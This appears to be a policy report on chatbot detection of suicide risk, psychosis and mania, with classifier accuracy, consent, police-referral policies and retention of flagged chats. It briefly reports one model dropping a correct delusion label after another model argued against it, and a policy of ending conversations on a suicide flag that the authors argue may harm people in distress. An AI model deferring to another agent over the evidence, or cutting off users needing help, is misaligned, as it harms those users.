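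Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026), in *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 short clinical cases, 20 each for distress without suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts without a plan, and imminent risk. Its replies became more safety-oriented as the risk rose, but it missed the suicidal meaning of an ambiguous case of suicidal thoughts without a plan. Hanson quotes the wording in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*: "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen". The model treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. Hanson calls the weakness a "critical gap". Several US states now require "evidence-based" detection, but Hanson knows of no validated method that would work at scale outside clinical settings.

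Larger studies also suggest a general weakness, which one missed case in a pilot study could not establish. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 2,046 messages from 12 public collections. The models were mostly reliable when someone stated a crisis openly, but all of them handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. An earlier study, summarised in Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025), found that chatbots' answers to questions about suicide were dependable at very high risk and inconsistent at intermediate risk. Both studies mainly graded replies, so they are indirect evidence about flags.

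*Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* tested detection on what patients wrote about themselves. The best language model given no examples scored 0.731 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one patient at risk and one who was not, it would rank the at-risk patient higher about 73% of the time. That accuracy is far too low for picking out a few people from millions.

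Context can help catch some of the cases a classifier misses. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the chat model recognised the symbols and offered crisis resources.

### Fifty years of predicting suicide

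Clinicians have tried to sort patients by suicide risk for about 50 years, first with questionnaires and more recently with machine learning on medical records. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and found that the algorithms did no better than the questionnaires. Specificity was high, at 91–95%, but sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, and only 6–17% of the patients labelled high-risk went on to have the predicted outcome.

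Spittal and colleagues also calculated how one algorithm would perform in different populations. They assumed it was ten times as likely to flag someone who would go on to die by suicide or harm themselves as someone who would not. 17% of its flags would be right for suicide within a year of leaving hospital after self-harm, compared with 0.1% for suicide in the general population. Some studies had reported much better results because half of the people in them were known cases, which made the rare outcome look common.

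Many clinical guidelines now discourage using risk categories to decide who gets treatment. For people treated in hospital after self-harm, Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing every patient's needs, treating the risks that can be changed, and offering aftercare known to work.

These results do not transfer directly to chatbots. It is easier for a company to detect that someone is expressing suicidal thoughts now than for a hospital to predict who will die within a year, and those thoughts can justify help even if the person would never have made an attempt. The results do apply when staff treat a flag as a prediction. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. They add that a person can move towards crisis and back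 within one conversation, so a correct flag may be out of date within hours.

### Psychosis

Delusions are harder to detect than suicidal thinking. A classifier for suicide can look for talk of death, but detecting a delusion requires assessing whether a belief is false and how firmly the person holds it. Researchers use signals such as ideas of persecution, claims of a special mission, a conviction that the chatbot is conscious, and physically impossible beliefs. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania together was 0.07% of weekly users. At that rate, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct for about 6% of the people it flagged.

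Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, tested three language models on transcripts of 122 diary recordings by people with at least moderate persecutory thoughts. A majority vote of the models scored 0.872 for detecting whether a delusion was present, on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Because every participant had such thoughts, the test could not measure how often the models would flag an ordinary person complaining about a neighbour. Two clinical psychologists who labelled the same recordings agreed on whether a delusion was present only 61.8% of the time, and a third expert settled their disagreements.

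Having models argue over hard cases made the results worse. One speaker worried that people were searching for them online to find "things to use against me", but also called these thoughts irrational. One model correctly labelled this as persecutory, then dropped its answer after another model argued that someone who doubts a belief cannot be deluded. A company that adds a second AI reviewer would need to check that the two models are not simply agreeing with each other.

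*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a chatbot company would face. The researchers had a language model label messages in the logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. Judged against the majority view of three human raters, the model found 80% of the users' delusional messages, and 67% of the messages it flagged were delusional. About 15% of the users' messages in these logs endorsed a delusion. Such messages are much rarer among the general public, so with the same error rates, a much smaller share of flags would be right. The researchers' definition excludes figurative, hypothetical, fictional and joking statements, but a classifier has to recognise those before it can exclude them.

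Delusional conversations can be hard to tell apart from fiction. One user in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet, and another engaged in repeated sexual roleplay with a chatbot that came to claim it was conscious. A novelist's chats could contain similar passages. The researchers intended their labelling tool to describe these logs, not to detect delusional conversations in general.

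Religious belief poses a similar problem. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), clinically trained raters used a guide with a "spiritual / messianic" category for users who believe they are receiving hidden knowledge or fulfilling a special purpose that others cannot see. Someone who believes God has called them to the priesthood might say much the same. A psychiatrist would ask whether the person's community shares the belief and whether they can still manage daily life, but the message is unlikely to contain either answer.

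A classifier can score well on an artificial test even if most of its flags would be wrong in normal use. The classifier in *AI Psychosis* (2026) found 88% of delusion-related Reddit posts, and 94% of its flags were right. But the researchers gathered 1,500 candidate posts of each kind, so delusional language was far more common in their data than in normal use. Their other published scores imply a specificity of about 98%, so if only 0.07% of the posts had been delusion-related, only a few per cent of the flags would have been right. The labels were also based mostly on the forum where a post appeared, and two annotators who checked 100 posts agreed with those labels 80% of the time.

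### Mania

None of the studies above tested for mania, and OpenAI combines psychosis and mania in one figure, so it doesn't show how common mania is on its own. The likely signals, such as losing sleep and writing a lot very quickly, also fit a student before a deadline. To distinguish mania from a busy week, a detector would probably first need to learn every user's normal habits, including those of the great majority who will never become manic. Testing a classifier only on delusions or suicidal language provides weak evidence that it can detect mania, because a manic person may express neither.

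### Whose messages the software misreads

Error rates can differ between groups of users, and an average doesn't show this. The word lists built for other settings did worse on teenagers' messages than the list adapted to teenage slang such as "kms". Bloom and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely between individual teenagers. In a younger group, aged 8 to 16 and at lower risk, only 34 of 54,221 entries were about suicide, and a larger share of the flags were false. This can happen even if the software treats everyone identically, because the share of flags that are wrong rises as the share of people in danger falls.

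Error rates can also vary by language. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared a model trained on Arabic calls with one trained on English machine translations of the same calls. The English model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and the Arabic model found 12, but the English model also raised six false alarms among the 42 other calls, compared with three for the Arabic model. With so few calls, these differences could easily be chance. Still, the study suggests that a company should not assume that a classifier tested in English works equally well in another language, or that a model built for that language will do better.

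Much of the research on delusions doesn't bear on this question, because all the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed were in English. There is even less evidence on dialects within English. The teenagers' slang shows how a dialect could cause false flags, because a phrase that sounds alarming to an outsider may be an everyday exaggeration within a group. Researchers would need to compare error rates across groups to find out how often this happens, since a group's higher flag rate could come from either more mistakes or more distress.

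### When false flags are cheap

Companies can answer much of this by pointing out, reasonably, that the number of false flags they can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai conversations to direct people to support, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that it triggers a crisis banner. In the first row of the table, 12 million people a week, about 1% of users, would see a phone number they did not need, but nobody would have to read their messages. Ash can show its banner when someone mentions a past suicide attempt but is in no current danger, and the conversation continues as before.

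At a PPV of 12%, there are about seven false flags for each true one, so a response is justified only if helping one person outweighs seven mistakes. A banner easily meets that test if it helps even occasionally. Human review might too, though reasonable people will disagree about how to weigh seven needless readings of private conversations against one chance to help. Sending the police is much harder to defend at that rate because a mistaken visit can do serious harm. For the state that affects 1 user in 100,000, there would be about 111 false flags for each true one even at 99.9% specificity. A company could therefore set a low threshold for showing a banner, a much higher one for human review, and the highest for contacting anyone outside the company.

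The reply works only if the automated response does little harm. As of February 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect users to crisis resources and end the conversation when a prompt seemed highly likely to involve suicide or self-harm. They argue that cutting off someone in distress may itself be harmful. A false flag can also stop a bereaved parent from talking about their child's death, even if no employee sees the conversation.

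## What do users expect, and what have they agreed to?

People who confide in a chatbot often have only a vague idea of what happens to their words. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used ChatGPT or another general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. Seventeen knew little about how the companies stored or used their conversations, and 13 had never read the privacy policies. Seven believed that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protected their chats as it would a conversation with a therapist. HIPAA generally doesn't protect these chats, because it covers health-care providers and certain businesses that work with them. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed that the ChatGPT terms she had clicked to accept included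 something similar.

These users mostly worried about their data reaching people outside the chatbot companies. Thirteen feared that employers, insurers or other outsiders would get it, and five feared hackers. Nine wanted chatbots to detect conversations about mental health and offer more privacy for them, for example by showing a warning or letting the user delete the chat afterwards. Chatbot companies use the same kind of detection to decide which conversations people should review.

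Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common these beliefs are. Kwesi and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, so their sample probably leans towards younger and more technically confident people. They held the interviews in August and September 2024, a year before OpenAI described its human review and police referrals, so some of these users may know more now.

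*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study of 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary. Participants told the chatbots about diagnoses, trauma and money troubles, partly because the conversations felt private. Those who knew more about companies' data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful. One reasoned that if the company was going to use her data anyway, she might as well benefit. Several had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because they trusted Anthropic's privacy commitments more.

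### When people accept disclosure

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they leaned towards doubting that their own chats would stay private, rating their agreement at 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Even so, 27% had used ChatGPT for mental health support.

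The researchers then used contextual integrity to test what makes a disclosure acceptable. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate this was from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied at random in which conversations were shared, who received them and where, and for what purpose. They also varied in whether the user had agreed or at least been told, and whether the conversations were anonymous and free of identifying details.

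The average rating was 37.6, on the disapproving side of the scale. Only the protections made a detectable difference, and it was small. Ratings fell by 4.2 points if nobody had told the user, by 2.0 if identifying details were left in, and by 1.4 if the conversations were not anonymous. Ratings were not detectably higher when people were asked for consent in advance than when they were only informed. They also did not differ detectably between hospitals and government agencies as recipients, or between advertising and assessing mental health as purposes.

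This result fits poorly with the theory of contextual integrity, under which the recipient should matter. Participants may have objected to any sharing, or stopped noticing the details after reading many similar paragraphs. The sample had a higher proportion of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population. No scenario described an emergency, so the survey cannot show whether the same people would object to a phone call that might save a life.

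A crisis alert is useless unless it identifies the person, so a company cannot offer anonymity or strip out identifying details. The only protections it can still offer, among those that mattered to these users, are telling them about the scanning or asking for their consent.

### Do users want the company to contact someone?

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder and had used chatbots for support. The participants wanted stronger safeguards and clear routes to human help, and opposed banning this use of chatbots. One woman wanted guidelines because a suicidal person might not "have the insight to accept" that they needed help. She also liked the idea of ChatGPT telling her therapist how she was feeling, because the therapist would find out sooner.

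But nine of the 20 thought that chatbots were inadequate in a crisis and that a person should take over, so they may have been thinking of other people's crises when they asked for safeguards. Purohit and Heuer also excluded people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, who are among those most likely to experience mania or psychosis.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* includes a survey of 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for support. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. The illness itself may make people refuse help, in which case a company might reasonably give their refusal less weight. Or people who have been seriously ill may know better what escalation is like. Most participants were already receiving clinical care, so their reluctance did not simply come from being unfamiliar with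 such care.

Participants' most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people. An alert to a friend or relative would impose the burden they were trying to avoid.

Opinion polls of the wider public offer only indirect evidence of what users expect. Rutgers Health's *Researchers Find New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health* describes a representative poll of 1,568 New Jersey adults in March 2026. Nearly six in ten supported regulating how chatbots interact with people who seek mental health advice, as did nearly three-quarters of those who had used AI for this purpose. But a person could support regulation to require alerts or to forbid them, and the researchers want further work on which kinds of regulation people support. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), published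 by the Pew Research Center, reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help. That view could lead someone to want more monitoring or to want people to confide elsewhere.

### What a careful reader of the policies would learn

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues examined what users could learn from company policies about when a company might contact the police. They analysed 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. These included privacy policies, terms of use, safety posts and policies on government requests. They compared the documents with eight criteria for a justified referral, most of which they based on US rules that let doctors, therapists and communications providers break confidentiality to prevent serious harm.

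A referral that fails a "required" criterion cannot be justified. A company may depart from a "presumptive" criterion only under a narrow exception it has published. A "recommended" criterion adds protection but is not essential.

| Criterion | What it asks | Strength | What the documents disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to such risks |
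| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to imminent risks |
| Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive | No company requires this |
| Judgment | Does a person decide, using facts in the conversation and factors published in advance? | Required | Only OpenAI commits to human review before a referral; no company publishes the deciding factors |
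| Recipient | Do the police receive only cases of risk to others, not self-harm? | Recommended | Only OpenAI draws this line |
| Minimal information | Does the company name the types of information it sends, and send only what is necessary? | Required | Only Microsoft names the types and limits the amount, without defining the limit |
| Later use | Does the state separately control using the conversation itself to punish the user? | Recommended | Not assessed, because this is up to the state |
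| Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedure, and tell the user after a referral? | Required in advance; recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI publishes both criteria and procedure; no company promises to tell the user |

A company would normally need evidence of an imminent attack and an identifiable target before referring a user to the police, but it could still refer someone who had bought a gun for an attack and had not chosen a date or a victim. A reviewer would first have to confirm that the person intended an attack and could realistically carry it out. If a user threatened to kill their family and then themselves, the company would tell the police only about the threat to the family.

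No company stated which facts lead to a referral. OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible risk" describes how serious the danger must be, but users cannot tell from it whether mentioning a weapon would be enough. The messages that led to the Florida arrest named a target and mentioned a gun, so they might well have met the criteria for severity and target. But Anthropic's terms would have told the woman only that the company may report users' messages to law enforcement "at our sole discretion", not what would prompt a report or whether a person would review it first. The same terms apply to anyone who picks Claude because it seems more private.

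None of the six companies promises to tell users after referring them to the police. Five do promise, with exceptions, to notify users when a government requests their data. A ChatGPT user should therefore normally learn that the police have asked for their chats, but may never learn that OpenAI sent them to the police unasked. Cheon and colleagues recommend notice after a referral but don't call it a legal duty, because none of the legal rules they examined requires a provider to give it unasked. They would also let a company wait until the danger had passed.

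### Two documents with different limits

OpenAI does best in this audit, but that depends on which of its documents takes precedence. Its April 2026 safety post limits police referrals to imminent and credible risks to others. Its US privacy policy, updated in September, is much broader and says OpenAI may share personal data with governments to protect its rights or property, deal with violations of its terms, or protect the safety of users and the public. OpenAI does not explain which document governs a referral.

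Cheon and colleagues decided that a statement specifically about referrals should override a general one about sharing data. Under that rule, OpenAI limits its referrals by severity and imminence, and to risks to others. If the general statement takes precedence, no company, including OpenAI, sets any of these limits. The three raters initially gave the general statement precedence, then adopted the other rule and judged the affected items again. They were unanimous about OpenAI's limits both times, so the different result comes entirely from the change of rule.

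Lawyers often treat a specific provision as an exception to a general one, which supports the audit's choice to follow the safety post over the privacy policy. But the privacy policy is newer, and people accept it or click past it at sign-up, while the safety post is an article on OpenAI's website. Someone deciding how much to confide would be wise to assume that the broader policy applies. The audit credits OpenAI with keeping self-harm cases from the police on either reading, but that credit relies on the August 2025 statement that OpenAI was "currently" not referring them.

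OpenAI has also changed its criteria for referring users to the police, and few users would have noticed. In February 2026, a person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had suspended the person's ChatGPT account the previous June but had not told the police about it. After the killings, OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it had made its referral criteria more flexible. It included the change in its April safety post, but not in the privacy policy it updated in September.

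The audit has several limits. All three raters helped write the study. They agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments and settled the other seven by majority. This shows that they applied their guidelines fairly consistently, but they may still have chosen the wrong criteria. Companies may also be stricter or looser in practice than their documents suggest. Microsoft's limit on the amount of information comes from a company-wide page that may not cover its chatbot, Copilot.

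The audit also leaves out alerts to parents and chosen contacts, so a company's result doesn't show how it handles them. Cheon and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta have explained which conversations can lead to an alert and who reviews them. They conclude that the companies could be as specific about the police.

### Does accepting the terms count as consent?

Consent normally requires that people understand what they are agreeing to, agree to it specifically, have a real choice and can change their mind. Accepting a chatbot's terms at sign-up does not meet the first condition, even for people who read them, because the terms leave out the facts that determine whether a referral is made.

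Users accept a chatbot's terms with a single click, which covers ordinary replies as well as scanning, human review and disclosure to the authorities. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues studied had started using chatbots for practical tasks such as work assignments. They gradually began discussing their personal lives, often without noticing, and one could not remember how it had begun. A person who accepted the terms to get help with a spreadsheet may be writing about suicide a year later under the same agreement. The terms may protect the company legally, but they are poor evidence that the person wanted the company to tell anyone.

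It is harder to judge whether users choose freely. Vecchione and colleagues argue that people who keep using a chatbot despite privacy worries have not accepted the risks just by doing so, because many cannot afford or find other support. One participant could not afford therapy at $200 or even at a reduced rate. Their sample was small and self-selected, and they acknowledge starting from the view that current AI governance was inadequate. A larger survey suggests that most users do have alternatives. According to Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, 74% of 353 Americans who had used AI for mental health or emotional support said in September 2025 that they would have someone else to talk to without it, while 17% said they would have nobody.

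A person with a loving family may still need to say something without the family finding out, so having someone else to talk to does not make the choice entirely free. Switching to another chatbot would not guarantee that privacy, because all six companies in the audit reserve a broad right to disclose users' data for safety reasons.

Users can withdraw their agreement by closing their accounts, but this cannot retrieve a conversation from the police or make a reviewer forget it. No company promises to tell people about a referral, so a user may not know there is anything to object to.

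A company could reply that it does not need consent when a life is at stake. Doctors treat unconscious patients without their consent, and few people think this wrong. This is a better defence than pointing to the terms of use, and the criteria of Cheon and colleagues similarly depend on the danger rather than the user's agreement. But it requires more of the company. A doctor can see that the patient is unconscious, while a company has only a conversation and a flag that may well be wrong. The company therefore has to show that the danger is probably real and that contacting someone is likely to help.

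### Choosing while well

People can also decide in advance how they want to be treated if they become ill, as psychiatric patients do when they write an advance directive while well. A chatbot user with bipolar disorder might similarly ask the company to message his sister if he writes through the night three times in a week. This would be much stronger consent than a click at sign-up, because he would be choosing the sign, the recipient and the response with a crisis in mind.

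The arrangement becomes difficult when he is manic, feels better than he has in years and tells the chatbot to leave his sister out of it. If the company obeys, the arrangement fails just when he needs it. If it refuses, it is enforcing his earlier wishes against his present ones, and it needs a way to tell whether he is ill or has simply fallen out with his sister. A clinician who knew him might be able to tell, but a company whose software cannot reliably detect mania has little justification for overruling him.

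A person can have suicidal thoughts and still be able to make decisions, so a flag for suicidal language does not show that they have lost the capacity to refuse an alert. OpenAI's opt-in Trusted Contact feature lets users remove their contact at any time. This respects their present wishes, but it also allows them to remove the contact when they are most at risk. Delaying removal by a day or two would protect some people, but it would also keep an unwanted contact in place during that time.

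### Teenagers

A teenager's agreement is even weaker than an adult's, and the usual solution is to ask a parent. With parental alerts, however, the parent who agrees to the monitoring also receives the alerts. This works well when the parent is the best person to help, but badly when the teenager is writing about that parent, or about being gay in a family that would not accept it.

Meta announced in July 2026 that it would alert parents when teenagers showed signs of distress in conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. In the passages that Cheon and colleagues quote, Meta describes a dedicated AI system that looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones. Staff check every flagged chat before an alert goes out, at least while the company improves its detection. When a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta will "err on the side of caution" and alert the parent, so it accepts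 more false alarms to miss fewer children in danger. Parents may well prefer this, but a false alarm also tells them that their child has been saying worrying things to a chatbot, and they may question the child about it.

The user studies above included only adults, so they can't show what teenagers think of this trade-off. A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old may also expect quite different amounts of privacy from their parents, and a single rule for everyone under 18 doesn't account for that.

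### People who appear in someone else's chat

Some of the people a reviewer reads about have never used the chatbot. One man told Purohit and Heuer that he had talked to ChatGPT every day while supporting his father through a cancer diagnosis, because he did not want to burden his father with his own worries. If software flagged one of those conversations, a reviewer could learn about the father's illness too. The son could agree to the review for himself but not for his father.

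Companies have no practical way to ask everyone a user mentions for consent, but they can limit what reviewers see and pass on. This is one reason Cheon and colleagues require a referral to contain only what is necessary. For example, police checking on a suicidal son do not need to know about his father's cancer.

Sometimes, however, a person discussed in the chat has the most to gain from disclosure. The woman suing OpenAI over her stalker's use of ChatGPT says the company should have warned the people he named. She had not agreed to appear in his conversations, and she objects that OpenAI kept them private.

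## What happens to the conversation and the flag afterwards?

A user who regrets writing "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas" can delete the chat, and the company will usually erase it within about a month. But if software has flagged the chat, a person has reviewed it, or a court has ordered the company to preserve it, the company may keep it for years, and may keep the score the software gave it even longer.

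### How long companies keep a chat

ChatGPT conversations, including archived ones, stay in a user's account until the user deletes them. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company has 30 days to erase a deleted chat, unless it needs to keep the chat for security or legal obligations, or has already stripped it of identifying details and separated it from the account. Files saved to ChatGPT's file library remain after the chat is deleted, so someone who uploads a scanned diary and saves it there has to delete it separately.

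A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, so a partner who picks up the laptop won't find it there. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

The table compares OpenAI's periods with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
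| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No period in the notice |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans | 72 hours |
| Flagged or reviewed chat | No fixed period if OpenAI has banned the content or the account | Up to 2 years if software flags it as breaking the rules | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it |
| Risk score | No published period | Up to 7 years for a flagged chat | No published period |

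Anthropic's policy shows most clearly how a flag can extend the time a chat is kept. The company normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but it may keep the chat for two years if its software flags it as a violation. Anthropic's wording doesn't require a person to confirm the flag, so a mistaken flag extends the record just as a correct one does. Anthropic can then keep the software's score for five more years without the conversation. During that time, nobody could check whether a high score for suicidal intent came from a plan or a joke.

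Anthropic's retention page doesn't say whether a flag from its suicide and self-harm classifier counts as a violation, so it is unclear whether these longer periods apply to someone who is only in distress. Telling Claude that you want to die presumably breaks no rule, but asking for a method might. So a suicidal user can't tell whether Anthropic will keep a deleted conversation for a month or for two years.

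OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026, version dated 18 May) also lets the company keep banned content and data from banned accounts for longer. Data from a suicidal user who has broken no rule should be kept for the ordinary 30 days, but OpenAI reserves the right to keep data longer for "safety" reasons, which could easily include a suicide flag. OpenAI doesn't specify how many days it keeps its safety summaries or whether deleting a chat also deletes its summary.

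How long Google keeps a chat depends on whether a person has read it. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, then keeps them for up to three years, even if users delete their history. It can't delete these chats on request because it no longer links them to anyone. Disconnecting a chat from an account protects the user's identity but also takes away their control over the chat. The same is true of chats that OpenAI has de-identified. Details in a chat, such as a suicide in a small town, may still identify the writer.

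Gemini users can turn off the setting that lets Google save their chats and use them to improve its services. Google still keeps each chat for 72 hours, and reviewers may read it to protect Google, its users or the public. If they do, the three-year retention period apparently applies.

### The flag as a new piece of information

Flagging the remark about Christmas creates a record that the account showed possible suicide risk on a certain date. That record is more definite than what the user wrote.

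The flag also makes the remark easy to find. The logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* average roughly 20,000 messages each, which would take someone more than 50 hours to read at ten seconds a message. A flag can lead that reader straight to the messages a person sent during a crisis. A company that stores flags by category could presumably also look up every account it has marked for suicide risk or psychosis.

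OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 policy that it doesn't "process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". This is hard to reconcile with a system that writes notes about users' suicide risk. A note that someone talked about killing themselves last week is information about that person's health, whatever OpenAI's purpose in writing it. OpenAI might answer that its purpose is to assess danger in a conversation, not to diagnose the person, and its description of the notes as factual and narrow supports this.

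### What else a company may do with it

Users of Claude can refuse to let Anthropic train its models on their chats, but a flag can override the refusal. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy under which the company will still use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies and advance safety research. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded a similar exception in terms that took effect in September 2025. Anthropic has revised the policy at least twice since then.

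This exception applies to some of the conversations that people would least want anyone to reuse. It is also easier to defend than most secondary uses, because a classifier that mistakes teenage slang for a suicide threat will probably improve only if its developers can train it on real examples of the slang. Google also lists updating its safety classifiers among its reasons for processing chats. A company could get most of this benefit by asking permission from people whose conversations it has flagged, as Slingshot did with users of Ash. But people in crisis might refuse more often than others, which would leave the classifier weakest on the cases that matter most.

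Advertising is a more obvious worry. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users if that changes. OpenAI personalises ads for people on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan, subject to their settings. The list of uses in its May policy has no exception for conversations about mental health, although OpenAI covers ads in more detail elsewhere. The statement near the end of the policy about not inferring characteristics seems to rule out choosing ads by suicide risk, but users have to work that out for themselves. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chooses ads this way.

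An old flag may also affect what happens to an account. OpenAI's reviewers consider patterns of behaviour over time, so a flag from a bad week in spring could change how they read an ambiguous message in autumn. If the first flag was wrong, it makes another wrong flag more likely. The user would have no reason to dispute the first flag if OpenAI took no action at the time and never mentioned it.

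OpenAI's May policy also allows it to share personal data with vendors that provide "support and safety services" on its instructions, and to pass the data to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that workers at other companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Most users would not realize from a general permission to use vendors that a contractor might read their account of a breakdown.

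### The New York Times orders

For several months in 2025, OpenAI could not keep its promise to erase deleted chats. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the newspaper and other plaintiffs wanted to search users' conversations for evidence. A court ordered OpenAI to preserve the conversations, including deleted ones. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called this an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. OpenAI appealed but had to comply in the meantime.

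The order stopped applying to new chats on 26 September 2025. The following month, OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. The stored data excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and only a small legal and security team could access it. If an American confided a suicide plan in June 2025 and deleted the chat the next morning, OpenAI may still have had it in October, although the user would have expected it to be gone by the end of July.

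Businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations and so had none to preserve. Everyone else relied on a deletion policy that a judge could suspend.

The court also made OpenAI hand over conversations. The New York Times initially demanded 1.4 billion of them in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The dispute later centered on 20 million, which OpenAI had randomly sampled from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator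 must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein also rejected the argument that handing over the full sample would invade users' privacy.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to an order quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The total is now 108 million. If these logs resembled the public collection that McBain and colleagues studied, they would include more than 200,000 conversations in which someone explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, though this figure is only a rough guide to scale.

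The risk to any one of these people is probably small, because OpenAI removed or masked personal details and restricted copying and printing, and the plaintiffs' lawyers are looking for newspaper articles. The 20 million logs leave out deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, which also notes that nobody outside the case can tell how well the de-identification worked. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in July, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI redacted so much that the sample became "unusable", and that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them. If these allegations are true, the same steps that deprived the plaintiffs of evidence gave some privacy to the people who wrote the conversations.

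### When the user is in the lawsuit

People involved in a case have much less protection, because the other side already knows who they are. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, a Washington Post investigation (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), describes a boy who sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, arguing that their apps had caused years of addiction and mental health problems. The companies denied this. Their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations and put them in the public record. In one, from October 2024, when he was 14, he asked the chatbot to help him understand something his father had said about the money he might win.

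The boy later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta, partly out of concern that he might not be able to endure a long trial. He had lost his privacy, yet one of his lawyers said the logs had "no bearing" on the outcome. The companies had a legitimate interest in the evidence, since someone who sues over harm to his mental health makes it the subject of the dispute. But a judge could have weighed that interest and still kept the conversations out of public files.

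Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. Lawyers and police certainly obtain logs more often than that, because neither has to present everything in court. Crisis talk can also reach a court in a case about something else. A Florida man told ChatGPT he planned to kill his ex-girlfriend, and the police documents on him mention that he had also talked of harming himself.

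Flags could make such requests more precise. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that opponents can demand an ordinary person's chats in a divorce, a business dispute or a case against an employer. A lawyer in a custody case who knew that a company stored suicide flags might ask for every flagged conversation instead of searching years of unrelated chats. No request for flagged conversations appears in the cases the Post found, but lawyers already ask for medical records in the same way.

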